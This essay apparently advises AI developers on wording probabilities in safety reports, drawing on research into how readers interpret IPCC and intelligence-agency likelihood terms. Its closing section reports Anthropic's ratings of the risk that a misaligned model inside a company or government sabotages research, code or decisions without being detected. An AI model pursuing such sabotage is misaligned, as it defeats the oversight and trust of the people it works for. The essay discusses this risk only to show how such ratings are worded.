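| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |

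Unlike the IPCC's ranges, these don't overlap. The IPCC defines "unlikely" as 0–33%, which includes an event with a 2% probability. On the UK yardstick, calling that event "unlikely" would overstate its probability more than tenfold. An AI report that uses the word therefore has to name the scale. Both intelligence scales are even coarser than the IPCC's at the low end, and the American one has no term for probabilities below 1%.

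Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) applied the yardstick to AI in its May 2025 report, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. The NCSC judged the development of fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyberattacks "unlikely" by 2027, which means a chance of about 25–35%. This is more useful than saying they "may" be developed, because readers can later compare the estimate with events.

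People will still dispute the comparison. By September 2026, OpenAI had found that GPT-6 Astra met its Critical cyber threshold, which concerns attacks without human guidance. But the NCSC may have meant attacks by real criminals or states, not a model's performance in a developer's tests. Even if such attacks occur, that alone won't show that the NCSC was wrong, since events with a 30% probability should happen three times in ten. Only a long series of such judgements can show whether events the NCSC calls "unlikely" happen 25–35% of the time.

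Some of the NCSC's later judgements are easier to check. Martin (2026) reported in November, in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, that the agency considers it "highly likely" that attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. The article doesn't include the term's definition, a probability of 80–90%, so most readers will have supplied their own.

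Even an agency with a probability yardstick can use the yardstick's words in their everyday sense. The web summary of the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) says AI is "unlikely to fundamentally change the goals of hostile actors". On the yardstick, "unlikely" means about a 30% chance, which is probably far higher than the writer intended.

UK government analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, based on their information, how rigorously they examined it, and how complex and fast-changing the subject is. They also state where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where appropriate, how to reduce it. AI assessments would benefit from considering how fast the subject changes, because a sound judgement about a model can be out of date within months.

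The American directive forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. The IPCC's "Very unlikely greater than 6°C (medium confidence)" would therefore be unacceptable in a US intelligence assessment. A research note from the National Intelligence University, which trains US intelligence staff, reports that senior officials' questions had shown there was confusion when assessments combined the two.

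Questions from officials are weaker evidence than an experiment and don't prove that two sentences work better. But the survey by Kause and colleagues found the same confusion among IPCC experts, who changed their reading of "likely" when the confidence level changed. A journalist or summary writer can easily drop one of the sentences, though. AI evaluators should probably follow the American rule, but keep the sentences next to each other and use the second to explain the confidence rating: "We think it unlikely (20–45%) that a larger trial would find a doubling. Our confidence in this estimate is low, because only 60 people took part."

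### The argument over numbers

The UK government uses words rather than percentages in its assessments because most of its judgements aren't based on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would look more precise than it is. American officials argued over whether to use percentages half a century ago. Marchio's *If the Weatherman Can* recounts how Samuel Wilson, the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, asked why his analysts couldn't give them as weather forecasters do.

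Dhami (2018) cites research on why Canadian analysts were reluctant to give numerical probabilities. The analysts found numbers hard to calculate when the uncertainty came from lack of knowledge, feared misleading readers with false precision, and worried that managers would use the numbers to score them.

False precision is the easiest of these to deal with, because a team can give a range that is no more precise than its beliefs, such as "between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000". Readers may remember only one end of the range, but words would hide how imprecise the judgement is. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of the estimates ran from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 100, a 200-fold difference. The IPCC's term "exceptionally unlikely" covers that entire range, so if those respondents had used the IPCC's terms, they would have appeared to agree.

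A probability can be scored against what happens, which is a reason to give one even if the forecaster fears a bad score. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If an event doesn't happen, a 30% forecast scores 0.09 and an 80% forecast scores 0.64. Nobody can calculate a Brier score for "may" or "cannot rule out". Under ODNI's directive, analysts also shouldn't avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong.

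But scoring works only for events that happen reasonably often. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 0.3%, there is a 97% chance that ten years will pass without one. If the yearly chance is a hundred times smaller, that figure rises to more than 99.9%. We would learn almost nothing about which estimate was right from ten years without a catastrophe. People who defend giving probabilities tend to overlook this problem, which means that nobody will soon have a track record of predicting catastrophes.

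Forecasters can still build a track record by predicting earlier steps in the chain, such as the result of the next uplift trial, the date when a model passes a test, or the number of attacks of a certain kind. Repeated failure at these predictions would be a good reason to ignore someone's estimates of catastrophe, though success wouldn't prove that they can estimate catastrophes. Developers could also use these records to decide which experts to ask.

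A published probability may also give a release decision more authority than it deserves, especially if the developer chose the experts and holds the evidence. This risk is serious, but a developer that releases a model has already judged the danger acceptable, and verbal ratings such as Anthropic's "very low" and "low" are too vague for outsiders to see how large a risk the company accepts. A number at least gives critics a specific estimate to dispute.

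Developers can also make a weaker claim, that the probability of harm above a stated size is no more than a stated percentage. Barrett and colleagues compare this with the claim that a system poses no cyber risk. The weaker claim is easier to support, and a critic can dispute it by describing a plausible route to harm that would raise the probability above the stated percentage.

A developer should normally give a probability for a capability if it has relevant tests, and for an attack or a catastrophe only if it has formally surveyed experts and will publish the range of their answers. If it has not done such a survey, it should say so instead of choosing a reassuring word. For the invented trial of 60 people, it could write: "We estimate a 30% chance that a trial of 500 people would find at least a doubling. We have not estimated the chance that anyone will use the model in an attack."

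## Choose probability words that readers will not misread

A team can make a sound probability estimate and still mislead its readers, because people attach very different numbers to a word such as "unlikely". Since 2009, psychologists have tested this with sentences from the IPCC. Printing the numerical range beside the word works better than any other format they have tried, but many readers still give a number outside that range.

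### What readers made of the IPCC's sentences

*Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) reports an experiment with 223 volunteers recruited around the University of Illinois, 60% of them students. They each read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. For each one, they moved a slider to the probability they thought the IPCC intended, then marked the lowest and highest values it might have meant.

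One group saw only the words, and another could open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time. A third group saw the IPCC's full range next to the word in every sentence, and a fourth saw a narrower range within the IPCC's. The table below combines the groups into those who saw a range in the sentence and those who didn't.

| Term | IPCC range | Median answer, no range in the sentence | Median answer, range in the sentence |
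|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without a numerical range, the typical reader interpreted "very likely" almost correctly but did not distinguish "unlikely" from "very unlikely". Individual answers varied widely, and a quarter of the volunteers put "very likely" below 70%. Adding ranges to the sentences reduced the share of answers outside the official definitions from 53% to 41%. Even then, the median answer for "very unlikely" was 17%, although the range in the sentence was 10% or less.

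Some of the sentences were hard to follow because the researchers had rewritten four of them to get enough examples of the negative terms. Volunteers had to interpret, for example, the claim that it is "very unlikely" that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent". Anyone who lost track of the two negatives would have given a high number. But the researchers found no systematic difference between sentences that used the same term, and two of the three "very unlikely" sentences were originals, so the rewriting probably doesn't explain the result for that term.

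In 2012 the same three researchers published a survey of a nationally representative sample of Americans. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reports that 21% of the survey's answers fell within the IPCC's ranges when people saw only the words, 19% when they also had the table, and 30% when the range was in the sentence. *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (Mother Jones, 2014) reports that the public read "very likely" as 62% on average and "very unlikely" as 41%. The magazine doesn't identify the survey, but the figures fit the one from 2012, in which "likely" averaged 54% and "unlikely" 44%. If so, the average readings of four terms that the IPCC meant to stretch from below 10% to above 90% spanned only 21 percentage points.

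These averages probably exaggerate the problem. Someone who misunderstands "very likely" can be far too low but only slightly too high, so a minority of careless answers pulls the average towards 50% even if most people understand the phrase. The main analysis in 2012 also left out answers of exactly 0% or 100%, which has the same effect. The share of answers inside the official range is a better measure, and readers still did badly by it.

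A third study, published in 2014, covered 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes the design. Almost 11,000 people gave valid responses to eight IPCC sentences. Half the design followed the IPCC's practice of putting probability words in the text and their numerical ranges in a separate table. The other half put the range beside each word. In every sample, people read the statements as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Putting ranges in the sentences raised the share of correct answers from 16% to 32% for "very unlikely" and from 19% to 37% for "very likely". Fordham University, where Budescu works, emphasised that the rate had doubled for the most extreme words, but about two-thirds of readers still gave answers outside the range they had just been shown.

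### Why the range belongs in the sentence

Few readers will look at a table of definitions near the front of an AI report, though most writers who define their terms will be tempted to define them only there. In the 2014 study, people with a link to such a table opened it for only one sentence in eight.

Wintle and colleagues compared four ways of presenting probability words to 924 members of the public, just over half of them Australian. The test sentences came from US intelligence reports, and the official ranges came from the US directive on analytic standards. A linked table of the ranges raised the share of answers inside the official range only from 59% to 64%, and a pop-up shown when the reader hovered over the word raised it to 65%. Putting the range in brackets after the word raised it to 82%. Fewer than half the people given the table or the pop-up used it, even though the instructions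 pointed it out.

| Experiment | Readers | Answers inside the official range, no range in the sentence | Range in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budescu and colleagues | 223 people at a US university | 47% | 59% |
| US survey, 2012 | National sample | 19–21% | 30% |
| International survey, 2014 | 25 samples | 27% | 40% |
| Wintle and colleagues | 924 people, mostly Australian | 59–65% | 82% |

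The 2009 experiment scored each person's average answer for a term, so its percentages aren't strictly comparable with the others. The improvement within each row is more reliable than the differences between rows.

Still, the gap between 40% and 82% is large, and differences between the two scales may explain part of it. The IPCC's ranges overlap, and its reports often give only one end, as in "greater than 66%", while the American ranges have two ends and don't overlap. Wintle and colleagues cite an experiment by Adam Harris and others in which people interpreted "unlikely" more as intended when they saw "0–33%" than when they saw "<33%". AI developers can easily give both ends of their ranges too.

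In the American results, readers put "likely" at 73% on average and "unlikely" at 29%, both further from 50% than the midpoints of their official ranges. So readers don't always interpret probability words as closer to 50% than intended, and the direction of the error depends partly on where a scale's designers set the boundaries.

One could therefore redraw each term's range to match ordinary usage. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015) did this with American answers from the 2014 study. Its preferred method put "very unlikely" at 0–15%, "unlikely" at 15–40%, "likely" at 40–75% and "very likely" at 75–100%. In the British sample, 50% of answers fell inside these ranges, compared with 27% for the IPCC's.

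I would not adopt these ranges for AI. Several are wider than a technical report needs, and people's answers fall inside a wide range more easily. The range for "likely" starts at 40%, so a developer could use the word for a result it expects not to happen. It is better to keep a scale with sensible boundaries and print them.

In their review of recent research, *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*, Dhami and Mandel go further and recommend precise numbers for important decisions. They point out that some readers take the top or bottom of a range as the true value, and that people with weak number skills do no better with words. They are right that a single figure is clearest, but a team whose estimate rests on a few experts' opinions may have no sound basis for choosing between 12% and 18%. Dhami and Mandel accept that a range may be the best option in such cases.

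### Other languages and prior beliefs

Translating probability words makes them more likely to be misread. In *Lost in translation?*, Harris, Corner and colleagues (2013) presented the IPCC's probability terms to 110 psychology students in London and 84 in the Chinese city of Jinan, and then to 80 people in a London park and 105 in a Jinan park. Participants saw each term without a sentence or a table and gave one number for it.

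In both Chinese groups, the median answer was 70% for "very likely" and 50% for "likely". The British answers were generally closer to the IPCC's definitions, but in the parks the Chinese participants came closer on "very unlikely". One person in London reasoned that "exceptionally unlikely" deserved a high number because "exceptionally" sounded positive. Harris and colleagues also found that the IPCC's Chinese report had translated "unlikely" with a word that means "impossible", which half of the Chinese students put at zero.

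Samples from two cities can't represent two countries, but the 2014 study supports the practical conclusion. When the sentences included numerical ranges, people interpreted them more similarly across the 17 languages. A range such as "20–45%" is much harder to mistranslate than "unlikely".

Readers' opinions about the subject can also affect how they interpret probability words. The 2009 experiment found no consistent link between people's environmental attitudes and their answers, but the two larger surveys found that interpretations varied with ideology and beliefs about climate change. Ho and colleagues connect this with motivated reasoning, in which people interpret evidence to suit the conclusion they prefer. In the 2012 survey, including ranges in the sentence helped regardless of readers' views. For the intelligence sentences, Wintle and colleagues found no link between political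 orientation and people's best estimates, though they asked only one question about politics.

People who think AI risk is exaggerated may well read "unlikely" differently from people who expect a disaster. None of these experiments used sentences about AI, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

### Do experts read the words any better?

Most participants were members of the public who spent a few minutes on isolated sentences. A regulator who reads safety reports every month has more practice and more reason to learn the scale, but evidence on professionals suggests that these advantages help less than one might hope.

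Ho and colleagues asked 34 Canadian intelligence analysts on a training course to rate how well each probability, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, fitted each of eight terms. On average, the analysts thought "remote chance" fitted best at 23%, slightly higher than "very unlikely" at 19%. The researchers then tested the official scales against data from 27 British analysts. These analysts' readings agreed with British Defence Intelligence's scale at the time in only 56% of cases. For most terms, they were closer to the American scale than to their own. Both groups were small, but their members wrote or used such terms in their work.

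Doctors also vary in how they interpret probability words. Dhami and Mandel cite research in which "possible" spanned 63 percentage points for some physicians, and in which patients took the same terms to mean a greater risk than clinicians did. The experts surveyed by Kause and colleagues often interpreted terms differently from the official definitions, even though they were contributing to IPCC reports.

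Some evidence suggests that officials can cope with numbers. Dhami and Mandel describe an experiment in which national security officials given precise probabilities instead of words made no riskier decisions and were no more overconfident. They were more willing to gather further information, which was sensible in the circumstances. Wintle and colleagues report that Alan Barnes had his Canadian intelligence unit add a score out of ten to its probability terms from 2004 to 2011, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Staff resisted at first because they thought the numbers would look like scientific measurements. According to Barnes, they got used to the practice and paid more attention to the judgements behind the scores. Barnes had promoted the scheme himself, so his account is encouraging but not strong evidence.

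Nobody in these studies read a whole report and then made a decision. Reading a long technical report might teach people the scale, but Harris and colleagues expect the opposite, because readers have to remember the definitions while following everything else.

### When readers mistake a range for doubt

Readers may also misread a printed range by taking its width as a sign of how sure the authors are. Løhre's *Wide intervals are perceived as uncertain* reports six experiments on how lay people judge interval forecasts. People associated wide intervals with uncertainty, even though a wide interval is more likely than a narrow one to contain the true value. Dhami and Mandel likewise warn that readers may confuse a range of probabilities with the sender's confidence in the estimate.

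On the IPCC's scale, "likely (66–100%)" has a much wider range than "very likely (90–100%)". The widths come from the definitions of the words and don't reflect the amount or quality of evidence, but a reader could easily conclude that a "very likely" finding has better evidence than a "likely" one.

Confidence levels can also change how people interpret probability words. The experts surveyed by Kause and colleagues read "likely" as closer to 50% when the confidence level was medium rather than high. Negative wording may add to the confusion between probability and confidence, because Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues found in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* that people associated terms such as "unlikely" with weaker scientific consensus.

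This evidence is more limited than the evidence on the words themselves. Løhre's experiments concern intervals for an outcome, not ranges of probability, and Kause and colleagues surveyed contributors, not ordinary readers. But the precaution takes only one sentence near the start, where a report can state that its bracketed ranges define the words and are not margins of error.

### When a language model does the reading

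Many people will read an AI safety report only through a chatbot's summary. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (July 2026) tested how well nine language models choose probability words. They gave each model simulated forecasts on subjects as different as floods, cancer and restaurants, each made up of 100 probabilities scattered around a central value. For each forecast, the model had to pick one of the IPCC's seven likelihood terms, then one of seven terms for how certain the forecast was, from "completely certain" to "completely uncertain".

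The main score ran from 0 to 1 and measured whether a model used stronger words for higher values. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 on likelihood, and the next best model scored 0.78. On average, GPT-5.4's choices were within 8 percentage points of the words' reference values. The other models were much further off, and all nine tended to overstate the likelihood.

No model scored above 0.40 on certainty, and GPT-5.4 scored just 0.37. The models mostly used moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain", regardless of the forecast's spread. Giving them the summary statistics directly didn't help, so the difficulty seems to be in choosing the words.

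The test's design partly explains the low certainty scores. Models lost marks for leaving terms unused, even though none of the forecasts was very uncertain. The most scattered had a standard deviation of only about 7 percentage points. Measuring uncertainty by the variance instead raised GPT-5.4's score to 0.57. Most of the models were also small, and OpenAI has since released far more capable ones.

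The study didn't test summaries, where a model only has to preserve someone else's words, but it does suggest where to look for mistakes. A model might keep "unlikely" but change "low confidence" to "somewhat uncertain", which would blur the distinction between probability and confidence. Before publication, a developer can ask several popular chatbots to summarise the report and check whether the ranges and confidence levels survive. If they don't, moving them closer to the main claim may help.

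### A drafting rule

Every time writers use a probability word for a finding, including in the summary, they should print both ends of its probability range beside it and give the confidence level in the next sentence. They should also avoid using "likely" and "unlikely" in their everyday senses, since readers can't tell whether the defined meaning applies.

Suppose a model fails all 20 attempts to break into a simulated company network. The team and its outside testers estimate a 15% chance that another month of elicitation would produce a success. On the American scale, that is "very unlikely".

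| Version | The finding | How it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Word only | "It is very unlikely that another month of elicitation would produce a successful break-in." | The median reader in 2009 took "very unlikely" to mean 33%, more than twice the team's estimate |
| Number only | "There is a 15% chance that another month of elicitation would produce a successful break-in." | The figure looks more exact than the judgement behind it, and reporters may add a word of their own |
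| Word with range | "It is very unlikely (5–20%) that another month of elicitation would produce a successful break-in." | Some readers will still answer outside the range, or take its width for doubt |

The third version is the best default. If the team can defend a narrower range, it should print that instead, as in "very unlikely (10–20%)". Budescu and colleagues recommend this because volunteers who saw narrower ranges gave narrower ranges themselves. A single number is better when the team has the data to support it, such as results from hundreds of similar tests from which it can calculate the chance.

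The same rule should cover interviews. When the IPCC called human influence on the climate "extremely likely" in 2013, the New York Times and the Washington Post added the percentage for their readers. Mother Jones points out that ABC News broadcast an official saying the phrase but never explained it. A developer's spokesperson can prevent this by saying "very unlikely, which means a 5 to 20% chance" in a single sentence, so that an editor can't easily cut the number.

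## Word small chances of severe harm

AI safety reports often have to describe a small chance of something very bad. Printing a numerical range beside "unlikely" helps readers understand how small the chance is, but readers also take the word as a hint about how good the evidence is, whether experts agree, and whether anyone needs to act. "A small probability" can describe the same chance but leave a quite different impression.

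### "Unlikely" and "a small probability"

Psychologists call "unlikely" a negative term because it directs attention to the event not happening. When asked to finish the sentence "It is unlikely that the area will be flooded, because", most people choose a reason against a flood, such as distance from the river. If the sentence begins with "There is a small possibility" instead, most choose a reason for a flood.

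In 2025, Juanchich and colleagues reported eight preregistered experiments, with 4,150 people in total, on what readers infer from probability phrases besides the probability itself. In one experiment, 481 UK residents imagined a climate scientist in a televised discussion who called a 3°C rise either "unlikely" or "a small possibility". People took the phrases to mean similar probabilities, 24% and 19% on average, but 48% thought the scientist who said "unlikely" disagreed with the other scientists, compared with 22% for "a small possibility".

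Another experiment put the phrases into newspaper headlines. In a headline about warming in Australia, "unlikely" lowered readers' estimates of how many scientists would agree by 1.17 standard deviations, a very large effect, and lowered their ratings of the evidence by 0.77. In a headline about rainfall in Africa, the effect on expected agreement was only 0.21 standard deviations, and the effect on ratings of the evidence was not statistically significant.

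The researchers then attributed a forecast of 3°C of warming to the IPCC itself and tested four wordings on 802 people.

| Wording | Scientists out of 100 expected to agree | Readers who thought it drew attention to warming reaching 3°C | Average concern, from 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Unlikely" to reach 3°C | 42 | 34% | 2.64 |
| "A small probability" of reaching 3°C | 59 | 75% | 2.66 |
| "A 10–33% probability" of reaching 3°C | 62 | 79% | 2.80 |
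| "Likely" not to reach 3°C | 40 | 39% | 2.70 |

The numerical range did as well as the positive wording. Saying what was "likely" *not* to happen did no better than saying "unlikely".

"Unlikely" can suggest disagreement because people often use it in conversation to contradict somebody. Juanchich and colleagues cite an earlier study in which speakers more often called a 30% chance "unlikely" if someone else had just said 50%, and "a chance" if someone had said 10%. A reader who sees "unlikely" on its own may imagine that someone else had given a higher estimate.

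People also associate "unlikely" with outcomes that have no support. In one study, participants saw a chart of 200 climate models that projected sea-level rises of 50 to 90 centimetres. When asked for an "unlikely" rise, 60% chose one that none of the models had produced, compared with only 11% when the phrase was "a small possibility". Those who chose a rise outside the projected range were also more likely to think the scientist disagreed with colleagues.

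One weakness of the question about agreement is that someone who expects severe warming may think few scientists would call it "unlikely" simply because the claim seems wrong to them. The last experiment supports this explanation. The wording mattered most when the forecast was lower than people already expected, and had no significant effect on perceived agreement for a high-emissions temperature forecast. If the same holds for AI, "unlikely" would seem least credible to readers who already expect a disaster.

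The University of Essex's statement *Public trust in science undermined by UN risk language* (2025) overstates the findings in its headline, because the experiments measured perceived agreement and evidence, not trust. It also suggests that "unlikely" may make people less willing to support action, but the four wordings in the table produced no significant difference in concern.

### Missed evacuations and needless ones

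*Negations in uncertainty lexicon affect attention, decision-making and trust* (Juanchich, Shepherd and Sirota, 2020) reports an earlier role-playing study in which wording did affect choices. Fifty-five people from a university's volunteer pool played a landslide expert who had to decide whether to evacuate an area. Each made 48 decisions, half based on forecasts with the IPCC's negative terms and half on forecasts with positive versions such as "a very small probability". After each decision, they learned whether a landslide had occurred.

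| | Negative wording | Positive wording |
|---|---|---|
| Landslide occurred, no evacuation | 11% of decisions | 6% |
| Evacuation, no landslide | 17% | 31% |
| All wrong decisions | 28% | 37% |

Positive wording led to more mistakes but also to higher scores, because players lost 50 points for a missed evacuation and only 5 for a needless one. They earned 20 for a correct evacuation. With those payoffs, it made sense to evacuate whenever the chance of a landslide was above about 7%.

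The advantage depends on those penalties. For every 100 decisions, positive wording prevented about five missed evacuations, a gain of 70 points each, but caused about 14 more needless ones. If people had made the same choices, the advantage would have disappeared once the penalty for a needless evacuation exceeded about 25 points, half the penalty for a missed one. An AI developer would need to know how much harm each type of error would cause before concluding that positive wording leads to better decisions about its model.

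Participants' preferences also depended on when the researchers asked. Participants rated the negative terms as more useful for making decisions when the probability was low. But when they imagined a community that had stayed put and suffered many casualties, they blamed the forecaster less and were more willing to trust the forecaster again if the warning had used positive terms.

### The severity effect

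The seriousness of an outcome can change the probability that readers attach to a word. In 2011, Adam Harris and Adam Corner published three studies of this "severity effect" using environmental hazards. They varied the severity of an event without changing how common it was, because severe events are usually rarer than mild ones and a simple comparison would be misleading. People took the same phrase to mean a higher probability when the outcome was worse.

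One explanation is tact. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022) describes research in which doctors call a tumour "possibly" malignant when they think it probably is. Patients often recognise the understatement and adjust for it. Readers who suspect a company of softening bad news might do the same.

Another explanation is caution. Failing to prepare for a disaster is usually worse than preparing for one that never comes, so people may settle on a higher probability to be safe. They would have this reason even if they thought the speaker was perfectly frank.

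Anthony Patt and Daniel Schrag had argued in 2003 that severity could have the opposite effect. People expect speakers to choose stronger probability words for worse outcomes, so they may discount those words. On a fixed scale, where "unlikely" means the same for a drizzle and a hurricane, readers would then underestimate the chance of the hurricane.

What specialists mean by a probability word also depends on the hazard. According to *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 professional forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less, and one put it at 8 slopes in 100. Some may have considered even a 10% chance of triggering an avalanche high.

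Because the error can go in either direction, a developer can't correct for it by choosing a slightly stronger or weaker word. A number leaves readers less room for interpretation.

"Low risk" is particularly easy to misread. Teigen cites a medical scale on which "low" means a risk below 0.01% and "high" means anything above 1%, but students and doctors took "low risk" to mean about 5–10%. A reader who took "low" to mean 5% would reasonably be alarmed by Anthropic's "low, but still not negligible" rating for known chemical and biological weapons. "Risk" can also refer to the probability of harm, its severity, or both.

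### "Can", "could" and "cannot rule out"

Writers who don't want to give a probability often say that something "can" or "could" happen. In studies Teigen describes, people learned that batteries lasted from 1.5 to 3.5 hours and then completed sentences about them. They said a battery "will" last 1.5 hours and "can" last 3.5. They also chose the top of the range for what was "possible" and what "could" happen, even when only 5–10% of the batteries lasted that long.

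In some studies, people who translated "entirely possible" into a percentage put it at around 50%. *Can > Will* (Teigen and Filkukova, 2013) likewise found that people use "can" for extreme outcomes but believe those outcomes are probable. This matters for safety warnings. In five experiments on cosmetics, drugs and other products, *Interpretations of "can" and "will" in Consumer Communication About Risks and Benefits* (Filkukova and Teigen) found that people thought side effects that "can" occur were more frequent than the intended benefits.

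A reader told that a model "could help a novice build a biological weapon" may therefore both picture the most serious kind of help and think it fairly probable. This is an inference, since these experiments used statements about batteries and consumer products, not AI.

It is harder to predict how readers will interpret "We cannot rule out". The phrase has two negatives, but the natural way to finish "We cannot rule out that the model helps novices, because" is with a reason why it might. In this respect the phrase resembles "possible" more than "unlikely", so some readers will probably read it as a warning. Others may read it as a legal disclaimer. This too is an inference, and an experiment with real sentences from system cards could settle it quite cheaply.

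Teigen's review lists "it cannot be ruled out" among phrases too vague to be useful, but recommends it in a sentence that gives a 90% probability of a 60–90 centimetre rise in sea level and adds that a lower or higher rise can't be ruled out. Readers of that sentence can work out that the probability of a rise outside the range is about 10%. AI developers usually give no such figure, so readers learn only that the tests failed to exclude an ability. Developers should add either an estimate or a plain admission such as "We have not estimated how probable this is."

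### Trust before and after the event

Developers may worry that admitting uncertainty will make them look incompetent. Juanchich and colleagues cite some experiments in which doing so made speakers seem less competent and others in which it increased trust.

How people admit uncertainty explains part of the difference. In 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues reported five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Admitting uncertainty about a fact reduced trust only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words rather than as a numerical range. In a study that Teigen cites, people trusted a manager who said "it is very uncertain" more than one who said "I am very uncertain".

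Evidence on how people respond to ranges is mixed. Jenkins, Harris and Lark's *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur* reviews studies in which people found ranges as credible as single figures, or more honest, but sometimes doubted the competence of whoever gave them. People also tend to prefer narrow ranges to wide ones. For weather and climate forecasts, though, Teigen reports that people trusted ranges more than single predictions and seem to trust a complete range more than a worst case alone. A developer that publishes only its worst-case estimate may therefore lose some readers' trust.

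In most of this research, participants never learn whether the predicted event happened. Jenkins and colleagues did tell them the outcome. Their 291 participants read a volcanologist's forecast that described the chance of a lava flow reaching 3.5 kilometres in one of four ways: "unlikely", "20% likelihood", "unlikely (20% likelihood)" or "20% likelihood (unlikely)". Participants rated the expert's knowledge and trustworthiness, learned that the lava had flowed beyond that distance, and rated the expert again.

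The expert lost credibility in every version, even though a 20% event should happen one time in five. The loss was largest with "unlikely" alone and smallest with the number alone. Adding the number in brackets after "unlikely" helped little, but people thought the forecast was less wrong when the number came first than when they saw only the word.

In two further experiments, with 243 and 246 people, a range of 10–30% protected the expert about as well as a single figure of 20%, and narrowing the range to 15–25% made no significant difference. The wording had no consistent effect on what people said they would do about evacuation or insurance.

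Given these results, "a 5–20% chance (very unlikely)" is probably safer wording for severe harms than "very unlikely (5–20%)". The experiments on comprehension favour the second wording over a word alone, but they don't show that the word has to come first. Jenkins and colleagues also report that putting the number first nearly eliminates the tendency to picture outcomes beyond the expected range.

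Positive wording can also damage credibility. Jenkins and Harris (2020), in *Maintaining credibility when communicating uncertainty*, found that speakers lost credibility whenever their wording drew attention to an outcome that didn't occur, even when the more likely outcome occurred. Because most rare harms never happen, a developer that warns every year of "a small chance of catastrophe" may come to look alarmist even if its estimate is right.

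### Does positive wording frighten people?

Someone could fairly object that "a small probability" nudges readers towards alarm. Needless evacuations nearly doubled in the landslide game. The wordings in the table didn't change people's own concern, but participants in the last 2025 experiment thought "a small probability" was *meant* to cause more concern than "unlikely".

The usual reply is that "unlikely" also nudges readers, toward doing nothing. The 2020 study accepts that neither wording is neutral and recommends choosing according to which mistake is worse. It favors positive wording for climate hazards and negative wording where false alarms do more harm, as in criminal justice.

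That is a poor rule for an AI evaluator, whose readers may disagree about which mistake is worse, though it may suit an agency responsible for evacuating a valley. A developer that wants to release its model benefits from "unlikely" and a group campaigning against the release benefits from "a small chance", but neither should be able to settle the matter through word choice.

Putting a number first avoids most, but not all, of the problem. Teigen reports that even quite low percentages lead people to think of reasons why a bad outcome might occur. One-sided limits also affect what readers focus on, since "more than" draws attention to the event happening and "less than" to it not happening. "Less than 1 in 1,000" will therefore sound more reassuring than "1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000", even if both come from the same estimate, which is another reason to print both ends of the range.

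For chances below 1%, the developer should leave out probability words. In one of the 2025 experiments, people took "a small probability" to mean 15% on average, which is 1,500 times as high as a 1 in 10,000 chance.

A report can then give the chance, the consequence and the evidence a sentence or two each:

- **Chance:** "There is a [lower to upper] chance that [event] will happen by [date], with [safeguards] in place."
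- **Consequence:** "If it did, [the most probable harm]. The worst outcome we consider plausible is [harm]."
- **Evidence:** "We base this estimate on [sources]. Our confidence in it is [level], because [main weakness]."

For an invented cyber finding, the result might be:

"There is a 1–5% chance that criminals will use this model to shut down a hospital network within a year, with our current safeguards in place. If they did, the hospitals would probably cancel most operations for several days. In the worst case we consider plausible, dozens of patients would die. The range covers the middle half of estimates from nine outside experts. We have low confidence in it because only two of them had seen our test results."

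On the American intelligence scale, the same finding would begin with "almost no chance", and many readers would stop reading there. Putting the consequence in its own sentence lets readers see that the harm is serious without guessing whether the writer chose a stronger probability word because of it. A developer with no defensible estimate can say so in the first sentence and still describe the consequence and the evidence.

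## Two published findings rewritten with separate confidence and likelihood

Two findings published in 2026 illustrate the advice so far. Anthropic rated the risk from misaligned models with one word that had to express both a probability and a degree of doubt. The UK's AI Security Institute reported a perfect score on a hacking test, which readers could easily mistake for a forecast about real companies.

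### From "very low" to "low"

A misaligned model pursues goals or takes actions that its developer would object to. Anthropic is concerned that such a model working inside an AI company or a government could tamper with research, code or decisions in a way that later contributes to a catastrophe. In a pilot report completed in October, Anthropic (2025) called this risk "very low, but not completely negligible" for Claude Opus 4.

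The pilot report stated confidence separately from likelihood. The company was "moderately confident" that Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals and couldn't reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected. It gave no number because it thought the routes to harm were too poorly understood for its staff to agree on a precise probability.

The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) kept almost the same rating, and it lasted until August.

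| Date | Models | Rating | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible | Moderate confidence in the main claims |
| February 2026 | Mainly Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible | None in the summary table |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Very low | The summary had said "low" until a correction |
| June 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Very low | Higher than for earlier Sonnet models |
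| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and Model 2, an unreleased internal model | Low | Increased uncertainty |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Low | Increased uncertainty |

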